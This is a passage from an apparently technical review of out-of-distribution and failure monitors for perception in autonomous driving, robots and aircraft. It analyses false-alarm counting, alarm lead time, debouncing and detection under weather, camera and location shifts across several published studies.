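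Dunik and Orejas instead calculated the probability of an alert in each second, given that none had occurred so far. If this probability is one in a million for the first sample, it falls to about 0.16 in a million after 100 seconds. For the approach requirement, they found that the alert probability allowed per sample can be about five times the figure for independent noise, or roughly 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing the budget by 15 is therefore about five times too strict, and the shortcut is about three times too lenient.

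The 15 seconds contain effectively about three independent chances of a false alert, rather than 15 or one. The shortcut fails because a small change is enough to push noise from just below the threshold to above it, and even slow noise changes slightly every second.

This calculation assumes a simple noise model with one known time constant. A camera monitor's false alarms may come from shadows, puddles or weather, which can last a fraction of a second or an hour, so a single correction factor is unlikely to fit. Running the monitor on continuous drives and counting the separate alarms is safer.

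### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) is an early study that counted this way, at least in part. Its monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns only from normal driving, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor averages the reconstruction error over the most recent frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

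To set the threshold, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors $x$ from normal driving:

$$f(x)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x}$$

They chose the shape $\alpha$ and the rate $\beta$ that make the observed errors most likely. In their worked example these are 15 and 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The threshold for a target false-alarm rate $\epsilon$ is the point that leaves a share $\epsilon$ of the fitted curve above it:

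$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution. With the example's values, the threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% target and 0.065 for a 1% target. The target is a share of frames, so at 10 frames a second even 1% allows 360 alarm frames an hour.

The test consisted of 72 simulated two-lap drives, one for each combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was normal, and the others added a day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a mix of these. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. Stocco and Calzana recorded the drives at 10 to 12 frames a second and cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds.

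They reserved the last 50 frames before a failure for a fallback and called them the reaction period. The monitor had to raise an alarm in the 30-frame window just before the reaction period. If the first alarm came during the reaction period, the failure counted as a miss. They did not score the 60 frames after a failure, called the healing period, while the car got back on the road. Windows that did not precede a failure in this way counted as normal.

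The results for the best-known version of the monitor, which uses a variational autoencoder, are as follows:

| | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted in time | 77% | 56% |
| False-positive rate, normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False-positive rate, changed light or weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |

A simpler autoencoder had similar false-positive rates of 10.6% and 5.3% in changed conditions. The gamma fit therefore met its targets in normal driving, but in changed conditions the false-positive rates were about twice the 5% target and five times the 1% target. This is unsurprising because the threshold was fitted only to normal driving, but a car needs a monitor for the changed conditions.

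The false-positive rates also depend on how Stocco and Calzana grouped alarms. When an alarm continued over several normal windows, they counted the first window and dropped the rest, reasoning that a fallback would already be running. The published counts suggest that this removed many windows. One version of the monitor, which never raised an alarm, was scored on 16,242 normal windows in changed conditions. At the 5% target, the variational version was scored on only 8,649, made up of 1,027 false alarms and 7,622 silent windows. If the missing 7,600 or so were all repeats, the alarm was on for 53% of the normal windows. The monitor would then have raised about 80 separate false alarms an hour, each lasting more than 20 seconds on average.

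On this reading, random alarms would catch about 53% of failures, so a detection rate of 77% is much less impressive than the false-positive rate of 11.9% makes it look. The reading is uncertain because the published AUROC of 0.924 is too high for raw rates of 77% and 53%. Either Stocco and Calzana also dropped repeats before computing the AUROC, or some windows are missing for another reason.

Long alarms would also explain why prediction barely got worse as the researchers lengthened the reaction period, even at six seconds before the failure. This result surprised them, and they attribute it to the large amount of unusual weather and light throughout the tracks, which could trigger the alarm well before a failure. If an alarm comes on when rain starts and stays on until a failure, it has a long lead time even though it mostly detects rain.

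SelfOracle's alarms had no effect in the simulator. Stocco and Calzana scored them afterwards on the recordings and left the fallback to future work. Their rule for counting repeated alarms therefore assumes a fallback that the recorded car never carried out. A car that actually paused for 60 frames and then drove on through the same rain could have paused several times during one of these long alarms.

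### Predicting failures from uncertainty

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced the autoencoder with two measures of the driving network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their steering commands differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures the spread of the results.

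Their data contain 265 failures from the same simulator. Some occurred in extreme or moderate weather, and others in sunshine with driving networks the researchers had deliberately made faulty. Because the frame rate differed between computers, they used one-second windows instead of fixed numbers of frames and scored each window by the highest score within it. They then fitted a gamma distribution to the window scores from normal drives. The target false-alarm rate is therefore a share of seconds, not of frames, and a 1% target allows 36 alarm seconds an hour.

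The table gives the share of failures caught one, two and three seconds ahead, averaged over the three kinds of failure.

| Monitor | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |

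SelfOracle did worst with the faulty networks, where it detected 41% of failures three seconds ahead. It checks only the image, and those images showed ordinary sunny roads. The ensemble of 50 detected 81% of the same failures, which is good evidence that monitoring the inside of the driving system helps when the fault is in that system.

The precision figures are less convincing. Grewal and colleagues describe counting false alarms on drives in normal sunny weather, so an alarm in harmless light rain, where SelfOracle's false-positive rate had more than doubled, would not count as false. They also reported each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best results on these data, which favours all of them. Their overall score, F3, weights recall much more heavily than precision, so a dropout monitor with an average recall of 96% and a precision of 22% in extreme weather still scored 71%.

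### Comparing the same moment in two runs

A monitor's score can rise during an episode even if nothing goes wrong. During an aircraft landing, for example, the ground gets closer, and the last images may be harder for the monitor to process than the first. If an evaluator introduces a fault halfway through the run and compares scores before and after it, part of the rise comes from the landing rather than the fault.

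Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this effect in *OOD-RL-Bench* with a simulated moon lander whose controller reads eight numbers, such as height and speed, instead of camera images. They ran the lander for up to 500 steps, introduced one of nine faults at step 166 and tested eight detectors. They also scored clean runs as if a fault had started at step 166. A detector that responds only to faults should get an AUROC of about 0.5 on these runs, but one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, got 0.81.

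Their remedy is matched-time scoring. For each run with a fault, they made a clean run from the same random seed and compared the two at the same time step. The divergence detector's AUROC on real faults then fell from 0.90 to 0.54, so almost all of its apparent performance came from changes that happen during a normal landing. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks and found that eight of them also "detected" faults in clean runs. Any study that compares the end of an episode with its beginning could have this problem, which is easy to check for in a simulator.

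Matched-time scoring still pairs single moments, so it does not measure how soon the first alarm comes. Mittag and colleagues therefore measured the detection delay, the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. The detector with the best matched-time AUROC (0.874) was also the slowest, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. It predicts the lander's next state and measures the error. Its threshold was the highest error seen in held-out normal data, so a fault could raise the error well above normal without setting off the alarm. A detector based on simple statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC (0.839) and an average delay of 49 steps.

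These averages include each run without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, which mixes late alarms with complete misses. Reporting the share of faults missed separately from the delay for the rest would be clearer.

A short delay can also be luck. One of the faults changed the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine, and the detector with the shortest delay on that fault had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms must have had little to do with the fault. If a monitor flags 5% of steps at random, it raises an alarm about 20 steps after any fault on average, so delays are comparable only between monitors with similar false-alarm rates. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues set nearly all thresholds to flag about 5% of clean steps, and the average delays still ranged from 11 to 225 steps.

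### How often a warning starts

A monitor that flags few frames can still interrupt a robot often. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* reports both the share of time under a warning and the number of times a warning starts. When a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, the study's best monitor ranked the steps just before a failure above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images, warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps in those runs. But warnings started 3.32 times per episode, so a robot that stopped at each one would have stopped more than three times per task on average.

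Some of these warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. The threshold also came from the same runs as the counts, so new runs could give a different figure.

Given the number of onsets, an alarm anywhere in the episode is also a poor criterion for catching a failure. If warnings started at random an average of 3.32 times per episode, about 96% of episodes would contain at least one, so a monitor whose warnings were unrelated to failures would still have an episode-level recall of about 96%.

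### When an alarm is too late

An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to prevent the harm should count as a miss. For a vehicle that approaches a fixed obstacle at speed $v$, reacts after a time $\tau$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$, the minimum lead time is

$$t_{\min}=\tau+\frac{v}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs an alarm about 1.5 seconds before it would reach the hazard at its current speed. The taxiing aircraft from the first section moves at 5 metres per second but brakes at only 0.25 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 seconds even if it reacts at once. An alarm three seconds ahead is therefore timely for the car but a miss for the aircraft.

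This affects how to read the table of uncertainty monitors. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that reported three seconds to be enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour. If a car needs the full three seconds, the large ensemble's recall is 84%, not its 94% average over the three windows. An alarm one second ahead may still reduce the speed of a collision, so it is worth recording, but it shouldn't count as a prevented failure. It isn't a false alarm either, because the hazard was real.

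Evaluators also need a rule for early alarms. If the monitored condition is the perception error bound, an alarm two seconds before the error exceeds the bound is false by the strict definition, although it may be the most useful kind. Evaluators who want to credit prediction have to state in advance how far ahead an alarm may come. SelfOracle's rule credits only alarms between 80 and 50 frames before the failure. An alarm that starts 110 frames before and stops 85 frames before would count as false, even though a car that responded by stopping would never have reached the failure. If the limit is very long, an alarm that is nearly always on will be credited with predicting every failure.

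The time of the failure can be uncertain too. In the OpenVLA study, a program logged a failure when the robot dropped an object, picked up the wrong one or stopped making progress, and otherwise when time ran out. No person checked these times. A robot may have knocked its target out of reach long before time ran out. An alarm between those two moments would appear to have a long lead time even though it came too late. Lead time should therefore be measured to the last moment when the fallback would have worked. Evaluators can find that moment in simulation by starting the fallback at different times and checking which runs end well.

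### Waiting before acting on an alarm

Engineers can avoid many needless stops by debouncing, which means starting the fallback only after several alarm frames in a row. If frames were independent, the earlier monitor, with a false-positive rate of 0.001 at 10 frames a second, would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, of raising false alarms on any given three frames in a row. Requiring three alarm frames would then limit the car to one false alarm in about three years of continuous driving, but would delay the fallback by 0.2 seconds.

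If the false alarms last 30 frames each, the same rule removes none of them. The car still has 1.2 false alarms an hour, and it responds to every alarm, true or false, 0.2 seconds later than it would without the rule. To remove them, the rule would have to require 31 alarm frames in a row. That would delay each response by three seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 40 metres. Debouncing works well against flicker but badly against false alarms caused by shadows, fog and anything else that lasts as long as a real hazard.

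Requiring three consecutive flagged frames before raising an alarm can also delay correct alarms by more than the two extra frames. Suppose a monitor flags each frame during a hazard with 80% probability, independently of the others. The first flagged frame comes after 1.25 frames on average, but the first run of three takes 4.8, because each unflagged frame restarts the count. Requiring three of the last five frames shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

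Averaging the score over recent frames, as SelfOracle does, has a similar effect. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues varied the number of steps over which their own detector averages. Increasing it from one to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. The delay grew by much less than 20 steps, probably because a strong fault lifts the average above the threshold after only a few high scores; a weak fault would take longer. At 10 steps a second, the extra four steps are 0.4 seconds, or about 5 metres for the same car. That matters little if the fallback has several seconds to work, but it uses up more than a quarter of the 1.5 seconds the car needs to stop.

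## How well do monitors detect changes in weather, lighting and sensor quality?

Drizzle, dusk or a slightly dirty lens changes a camera image but not the scene's content. A modest change of this kind is called a near shift, and a drastic one, such as dense fog, is called a far shift. Near shifts are difficult to monitor because the perception network may already be making more errors while the images still look almost normal. The network may also remain accurate, in which case an alarm is correct only if the monitor is meant to detect rain rather than errors, as with the rainy taxiing image. Most published scores for weather and image quality measure only how well monitors detect the change itself.

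### Why mild changes are hard to detect

Suppose that a monitor's scores on ordinary images follow a bell curve, and that bad weather raises every score by $d$ standard deviations without changing the spread. The AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that catches 95% of the bad-weather images also flags a share $\Phi(1.645-d)$ of the ordinary ones. A threshold that flags only 5% of the ordinary images catches a share $\Phi(d-1.645)$ of the bad-weather ones.

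| Rise in score, $d$ | AUROC | Ordinary images flagged when catching 95% | Bad-weather images caught when flagging 5% of ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% | 91% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.92, at these two thresholds the monitor either flags more than a third of ordinary images or misses more than a third of the bad-weather ones. The overlap in scores would do little harm if the network's errors increased only in weather bad enough to separate the scores, but nothing guarantees this.

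### Runway detection with corrupted images

Dario and colleagues measured alarms and errors on the same runway images. They trained their detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The ODD monitor checked the geometry of the approach. The OOD monitor used four image statistics: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor flagged a detection when the detector's internal values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

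The following table gives their results on uncorrupted images as Safety Gain (SG), Residual Hazard (RH) and Availability Cost (AC). The last two columns convert these scores into the share of images each monitor flagged, among those the model got wrong and among those it got right.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Wrong images flagged | Right images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach geometry | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
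| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors have almost the same SG, but only the feature monitor did much better than random alarms would have. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains from combining the monitors as evidence that they complement each other, but this evidence is weak. Three monitors that independently flagged 23%, 20% and 20% of the wrong images would together catch about 51%, slightly more than these three did. The nearly additive gains show that the monitors flag different images, but random monitors would do so too.

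Dario and colleagues then corrupted every test image in five ways at three severities. The corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the geometry monitor could not react to them, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors. The next table gives the results as percentages of all images.

| Corruption, severity | Share of images wrong | Image statistics: SG / RH / AC | Internal features: SG / RH / AC |
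|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1 | 23.8 / 4.3 / 57.2 | 6.6 / 21.5 / 8.5 |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1 | 44.6 / 0.5 / 53.7 | 12.8 / 32.3 / 9.0 |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5 | 60.5 / 0.0 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 40.1 / 9.8 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 24.6 | 7.3 / 17.3 / 26.7 | 5.5 / 19.2 / 8.2 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42.1 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 32.7 / 11.6 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 61.6 | 61.6 / 0.0 / 38.4 | 13.0 / 48.6 / 15.4 |
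| Fog 1 | 24.2 | 8.9 / 15.3 / 31.1 | 5.0 / 19.2 / 7.6 |
| Fog 2 | 26.1 | 19.9 / 6.2 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 20.4 / 8.6 |
| Fog 3 | 29.3 | 28.1 / 1.2 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 21.3 / 9.0 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2 | 5.2 / 22.0 / 14.4 | 4.9 / 22.3 / 9.2 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6 | 6.0 / 32.7 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 32.6 / 10.8 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7 | 28.4 / 12.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 32.4 / 10.4 |
| Noise 1 | 31.9 | 31.9 / 0.0 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 28.0 / 11.4 |
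| Noise 2 | 60.0 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 56.3 / 14.6 |
| Noise 3 | 81.6 | 81.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 76.9 / 8.5 |

The image-statistics monitor flagged nearly every image in six of the fifteen conditions, while the feature monitor never flagged more than about 30% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the feature monitor is the weaker of the two on corrupted images, but its detection rate didn't fall under every corruption. It caught 20% of the images the perception model got wrong when the images were uncorrupted, 34% under the strongest brightness corruption, and only 6% under the strongest noise.

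Under that noise, the monitor also flagged 46% of the images that the detector had got right, so its alarms were worse than random. This is probably because it checks the internal values only for runways the detector has found. If the noise hides the runway completely, the monitor has no detection to check and raises no alarm, although the image counts as an error.

The monitor of image statistics has a different weakness. It detected that images had been altered, but within each condition it flagged the images the detector got right at nearly the same rate as those it got wrong. Its best result was under mild brightness, where it flagged 85% of the wrong images and 80% of the right ones. The gap is wider when averaged over all fifteen conditions, at 82% and 71%, because strong corruptions produce both more alarms and more errors. The feature monitor's averages are 19% and 17%.

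A monitor's alarm rate can differ widely from the detector's error rate. Frosted blur at medium severity raised the share of images with detector errors from 20% to 39%, but the monitor of image statistics flagged 19% of the images, the same as without corruption. Fog at medium severity raised the share with errors only to 26%, but the same monitor flagged 79% of the images.

Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That reasoning doesn't apply to the false alarms on uncorrupted images, which made up 15% of the test set. The network's training and test images came from different runways, and that difference may have been enough to trigger the monitor.

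### How severity affects detection

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a monitor specifically for damaged images. They attached a small network to an object detector and trained it on pairs of different photographs with the same damage, such as blur followed by compression. The network learns to give both photographs of a pair similar descriptions, and to give photographs with different damage different ones. The descriptions, which are lists of numbers, then form a map of kinds of damage, which Becker and colleagues call a degradation manifold. The score of an image $x$ is its distance from the average description of clean images:

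$$S(x)=1-z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

where $z(x)$ is the description of the image and $\mu$ the clean average, both scaled to length 1. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per image on a desktop graphics card, so speed is unlikely to limit its use.

They tested it on everyday photographs with a mixture of corruptions at five severities, none applied exactly as in training. The table compares this monitor with three alternatives at the mildest and strongest severities. One uses histograms of the detector's internal activations, another uses features from ARNIQA (a model trained to judge image quality), and the third uses an object detector's confidence.

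| Monitor | AUROC, mildest | AUROC, strongest | Clean images flagged when catching 95%, mildest | Clean images flagged when catching 95%, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 0.886 | 0.971 | 57% | 9% |
| ARNIQA features | 0.736 | 0.857 | 52% | 50% |
| Activation histograms | 0.644 | 0.862 | 85% | 60% |
| Detector confidence | 0.529 | 0.777 | 94% | 86% |

Random alarms would flag 95% of clean images, so confidence is nearly useless against mild corruption. Even BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score computed only from the pixels, had an AUROC of 0.747 at the mildest severity. Becker and colleagues explain that confidence depends on the detector finding something. When damage is severe enough to hide every object, there may be no doubtful detections left to lower the confidence. The runway monitor had much the same problem with noise.

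The manifold monitor's AUROC was less than 0.09 lower at the mildest severity than at the strongest, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection was more than six times as high. At that detection rate, it flagged slightly more clean images than the ARNIQA features did, despite its much higher AUROC. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of clean images, it missed 26% of the mildly corrupted images and 9% of the strongly corrupted ones.

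The results for single corruptions help to explain this. At the mildest severity, the AUROC is above 0.98 for noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, but only about 0.55 for brightening and for spatter (drops of water or mud on the lens). The overall figure of 0.886 therefore averages corruptions that the monitor almost always detects with others that it barely detects. To catch 95% of the mixture, the threshold has to be low enough to flag many images whose scores are typical of clean images.

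The mildest severity level also differs in strength between benchmarks. Becker and colleagues used two collections of corruptions, and the AUROC for detecting Gaussian blur at severity 1 is 0.998 in one and 0.48 in the other. For darkening, the closest of these corruptions to dusk, the AUROC stays at about 0.5 through severity 4 and jumps to 0.98 at severity 5. An average over severities would hide this jump, and a monitor tested only at severity 5 would appear to detect darkening well.

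Becker and colleagues also checked whether corruptions that are easier to detect do more harm, by comparing the monitor's AUROC with the object detector's loss of accuracy across 24 corruptions at five severities. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the more detectable corruptions generally did more harm. The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, partly because the AUROC can't rise above 1 while the loss of accuracy goes on growing. The rank correlation is good evidence that the monitor responds to the kinds of damage that matter. But each data point is a whole set of images with the same corruption, so the correlation doesn't show whether the monitor can pick out the individual images on which the detector fails. The runway results suggest that doing so is much harder.

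A monitor of this kind therefore seems more useful for deciding how a vehicle should drive through a stretch of bad weather than for accepting or rejecting single images. That decision depends mainly on whether errors are more common in the current conditions, and less on which frame contains them.

### Real rain, snow and fog

Becker and colleagues then tested the monitor on three datasets of real driving images: Seeing Through Fog, BDD100K and DSERT-RoLL. They compared clear-weather images with bad-weather images, using one version of the monitor trained without weather effects and another trained on synthetic ones.

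| Real conditions | AUROC without synthetic weather in training | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow, DSERT-RoLL | 0.513 | 0.810 |
| Heavy snow, DSERT-RoLL | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| Heavy snow, Seeing Through Fog | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Light rain, DSERT-RoLL | 0.603 | 0.776 |
| Heavy rain, DSERT-RoLL | 0.642 | 0.813 |
| Heavy rain, BDD100K | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| Heavy rain, Seeing Through Fog | 0.788 | 0.867 |
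| Dense fog, DSERT-RoLL | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| Dense fog, Seeing Through Fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |

Training on synthetic weather helped in all nine comparisons, so it transfers to real weather. In Becker and colleagues' DSERT-RoLL results, the gain was much larger for light snow (30 points) than for heavy snow (10 points), and about the same for light and heavy rain (17 points each), although they write that the gain was smaller in light weather than in heavy weather. The light-snow gain is encouraging for near shifts, because the version trained without synthetic weather could not tell light snow from clear weather at all.

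However, the corrected scores for light weather are still low. If the bell-curve model above holds, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.81 has to flag about two-thirds of clear-weather images to catch 95% of light-snow images. With the 0.953 for heavy snow, it would still have to flag nearly a quarter of clear-weather images to catch 95% of heavy-snow images.

Synthetic tests also make detection look easier than it is. The version without synthetic weather in training had an AUROC of 0.987 on the mildest artificial fog but only 0.774 and 0.910 on real dense fog. Part of the difference may arise because the clean and foggy images in the synthetic test show the same scenes, while the real images come from different places and times. Clear-weather images also vary in ways that the monitor may wrongly flag as damage. An evaluator with only artificial fog can use it to compare monitors, but the scores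 will probably be higher than they would be on real roads.

The gap may be larger in ordinary operation, because Becker and colleagues removed ambiguous images from the rain sets. For example, they did not count a wet road without visible rain as rain. This suits a test of strong shifts but excludes many of the near shifts that a car meets. Results also differ a lot between collections. With synthetic weather in training, the AUROC for heavy snow is 0.953 in one collection and 0.719 in another, so a figure for "heavy snow" means little unless the camera and place are also given.

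All the weather results use the weather itself as the ground truth. Measuring false alarms against the detector's errors would require labeling the objects in the rainy images and comparing the detector's output with those labels.

### New cities and different cameras

A change of place or camera can also upset a monitor, even if the weather stays the same. An earlier study by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested this on three networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. All three learned from Cityscapes, a collection of images mostly from German cities. The monitor compares the network's output $o$ for a pixel with the outputs for correctly classified training pixels of the same predicted class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

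$$\text{MD}_c(o)=\sqrt{(o-\mu_c)\,S_c^{-1}\,(o-\mu_c)^{\top}}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $S_c$ are the mean and covariance of those training outputs for class $c$. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training outputs hardly varied. The monitor rejects pixels whose distance exceeds a threshold.

Henriksson and colleagues measured the risk and coverage at each threshold. Coverage is the share of labeled pixels that the monitor accepts. Risk is 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the area that they cover together. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels accepted. The table gives the range over the three networks. The AUROC measures how well the distance separates wrongly classified pixels from correct ones,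 not how well it detects the change of place.

| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC for errors | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 (validation), Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

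In new cities from the same collection, rejecting 1 or 2% of the pixels was enough to meet the 15% limit. On the American images, even the best network had a risk of 28.6% with half of the pixels rejected. The networks made more errors on these images, and the monitor was worse at recognizing them. A monitor that relies on the network's own output is vulnerable to this problem because the same change can degrade both.

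For one network, PSPNet, making the threshold stricter raised the risk on several test sets, because the monitor removed a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones. PSPNet was the most accurate of the three networks on Cityscapes, but another was clearly better on the American images, so accuracy on Cityscapes was a poor guide to which system would cope with a change.

Some of the decline may come from the labels, because A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so a network can be marked wrong for following the convention it learned. Labels are less likely to explain the BDD100K results, since its classes match those of Cityscapes, but the different direction of some of its cameras may have contributed. However, the test was too lenient because Henriksson and colleagues chose the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they say would not be feasible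 in operation.

The manifold monitor held up much better on unfamiliar datasets. Becker and colleagues trained it on everyday photographs and tested it without adjustment on five collections of road and drone images, where its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.95 at the mildest severity and at least 0.96 at the strongest. But its task was easier because it had to recognize artificial damage rather than errors. If a new camera raised all the scores equally, the AUROC would not fall, because it compares clean and damaged images from the same collection, but a fixed threshold would produce many more false alarms. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating the threshold when the camera changes.

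### Combining evidence from several images

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared monitors that check one image at a time with tests on groups of images. A network trained to classify aerial photographs fell from 98% to 84% accuracy when given photographs of the same classes of scene from another collection. Six single-image monitors had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77 for telling the two collections apart. When set to catch 95% of the images from the new collection, they also flagged 83 to 88% of those from the original one. The monitor with the highest AUROC did not have the fewest false alarms at that setting.

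Statistical tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally did better, and they improved with group size. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares the whole distribution of values in a group with that in a reference set, detected the change reliably even with 16 images. This fits the bell-curve model. The average of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the spread of a single score, so a rise of half a standard deviation becomes a rise of two, and the AUROC goes from 0.64 to 0.92.

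The improvement would probably be smaller on a moving vehicle, because sixteen successive frames show almost the same scene. An ordinary street may also differ from a reference set that mixes hundreds of streets, and a group test could flag this difference as a shift. Almansour and Tonguz scored the group tests by the share of shifted groups that triggered an alarm, which doesn't count such false alarms. Their timings also leave out the time needed to collect the images.

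### Rain in a running simulation

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) give a closed-loop example in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained a network to steer a car in the CARLA simulator with rain and brightness set to at most 50%. With rain at 60%, the network's steering errors led to a crash into a side wall. Their monitor compresses each image into a few numbers, compares these with the numbers for normal images and accumulates the evidence over 20 frames. When it raises an alarm, the simulator's autopilot takes over the steering.

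The test used five 20-second scenes. In one scene, the conditions stayed within the training range and the monitor raised no alarm. In three others, rain, brightness or both left the training range after two seconds, and the monitor raised an alarm each time. It also identified which had changed by tracking the compressed numbers that respond most to rain or to brightness. In the fifth scene, the weather stayed within the training range but the road was new, and the monitor again raised an alarm. Whether that alarm was false depends on how well the network could steer on the new road.

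These five scenes show that the mechanism can work, but they can't establish error rates. Ramakrishna and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after trial runs, and the rain changed abruptly from 40% to 60%, so the scenes don't test a slow change such as dusk. The car moved at only half a metre per second. At 13 frames a second, it would travel less than a metre during a delay of 20 frames, while a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 20 metres. Their formulas for precision and recall are the reverse of the usual ones, which matters when comparing their scores with those of other studies.

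### A camera that freezes

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) note in *CODiT* that rain, fog and snow are visible in a single image, but some sensor faults are not. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, each frame looks normal. In their simulated test, the monitor of Ramakrishna and colleagues and a similar one both did poorly on frozen video. Both monitors combine scores from several frames, but this doesn't help when every frame gets the same normal score.

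Their own monitor, CODiT, trains a network on short clips of normal driving to recognize how each clip has been altered, for example by reversing it, shuffling its frames or playing it at double speed. The network can't do this on a frozen clip, because reversing or shuffling identical frames changes nothing, so its errors reveal the fault. CODiT has an upper bound on its false-alarm rate, but the bound covers only clips from the same conditions as the calibration data. Harmless drizzle that was absent from those data could trigger alarms more often than the bound allows.

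Comparing successive frames directly would be a simpler way to detect a completely frozen camera, because noise makes two real images differ slightly even when the vehicle is standing still. But it would not detect a skidding car, another of their examples of a hazard that appears only in the sequence. An image-quality monitor would detect neither, and if the camera froze on a clear picture, it would keep reporting good conditions while the car was moving.

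## What does a false alarm cost when it triggers a fallback?

In the rain, fog and runway tests, monitors often raised alarms on images that the perception network had interpreted correctly. The consequences of such a false alarm depend on the fallback. A three-second false alarm may delay a car by five seconds or force an aircraft to abandon a landing, and some fallbacks endanger other people.

### One false alarm, four fallbacks

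Take the monitor from the earlier example, which raises 1.2 false alarms an hour, each lasting three seconds. If the fallback is to brake in lane, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour stops in about two seconds, stands for one second until the alarm ends, and needs about seven seconds to regain its speed. It loses about five seconds compared with a car that kept going. The main new hazard is a rear-end collision. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a reaction time $\tau$, the gap between the two cars shrinks by

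$$\Delta g = \Delta v\,\tau$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed that the first car loses. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a full stop from 30 miles an hour uses up 20 m. A driver following one second behind has a gap of only 13 m and would hit the car.

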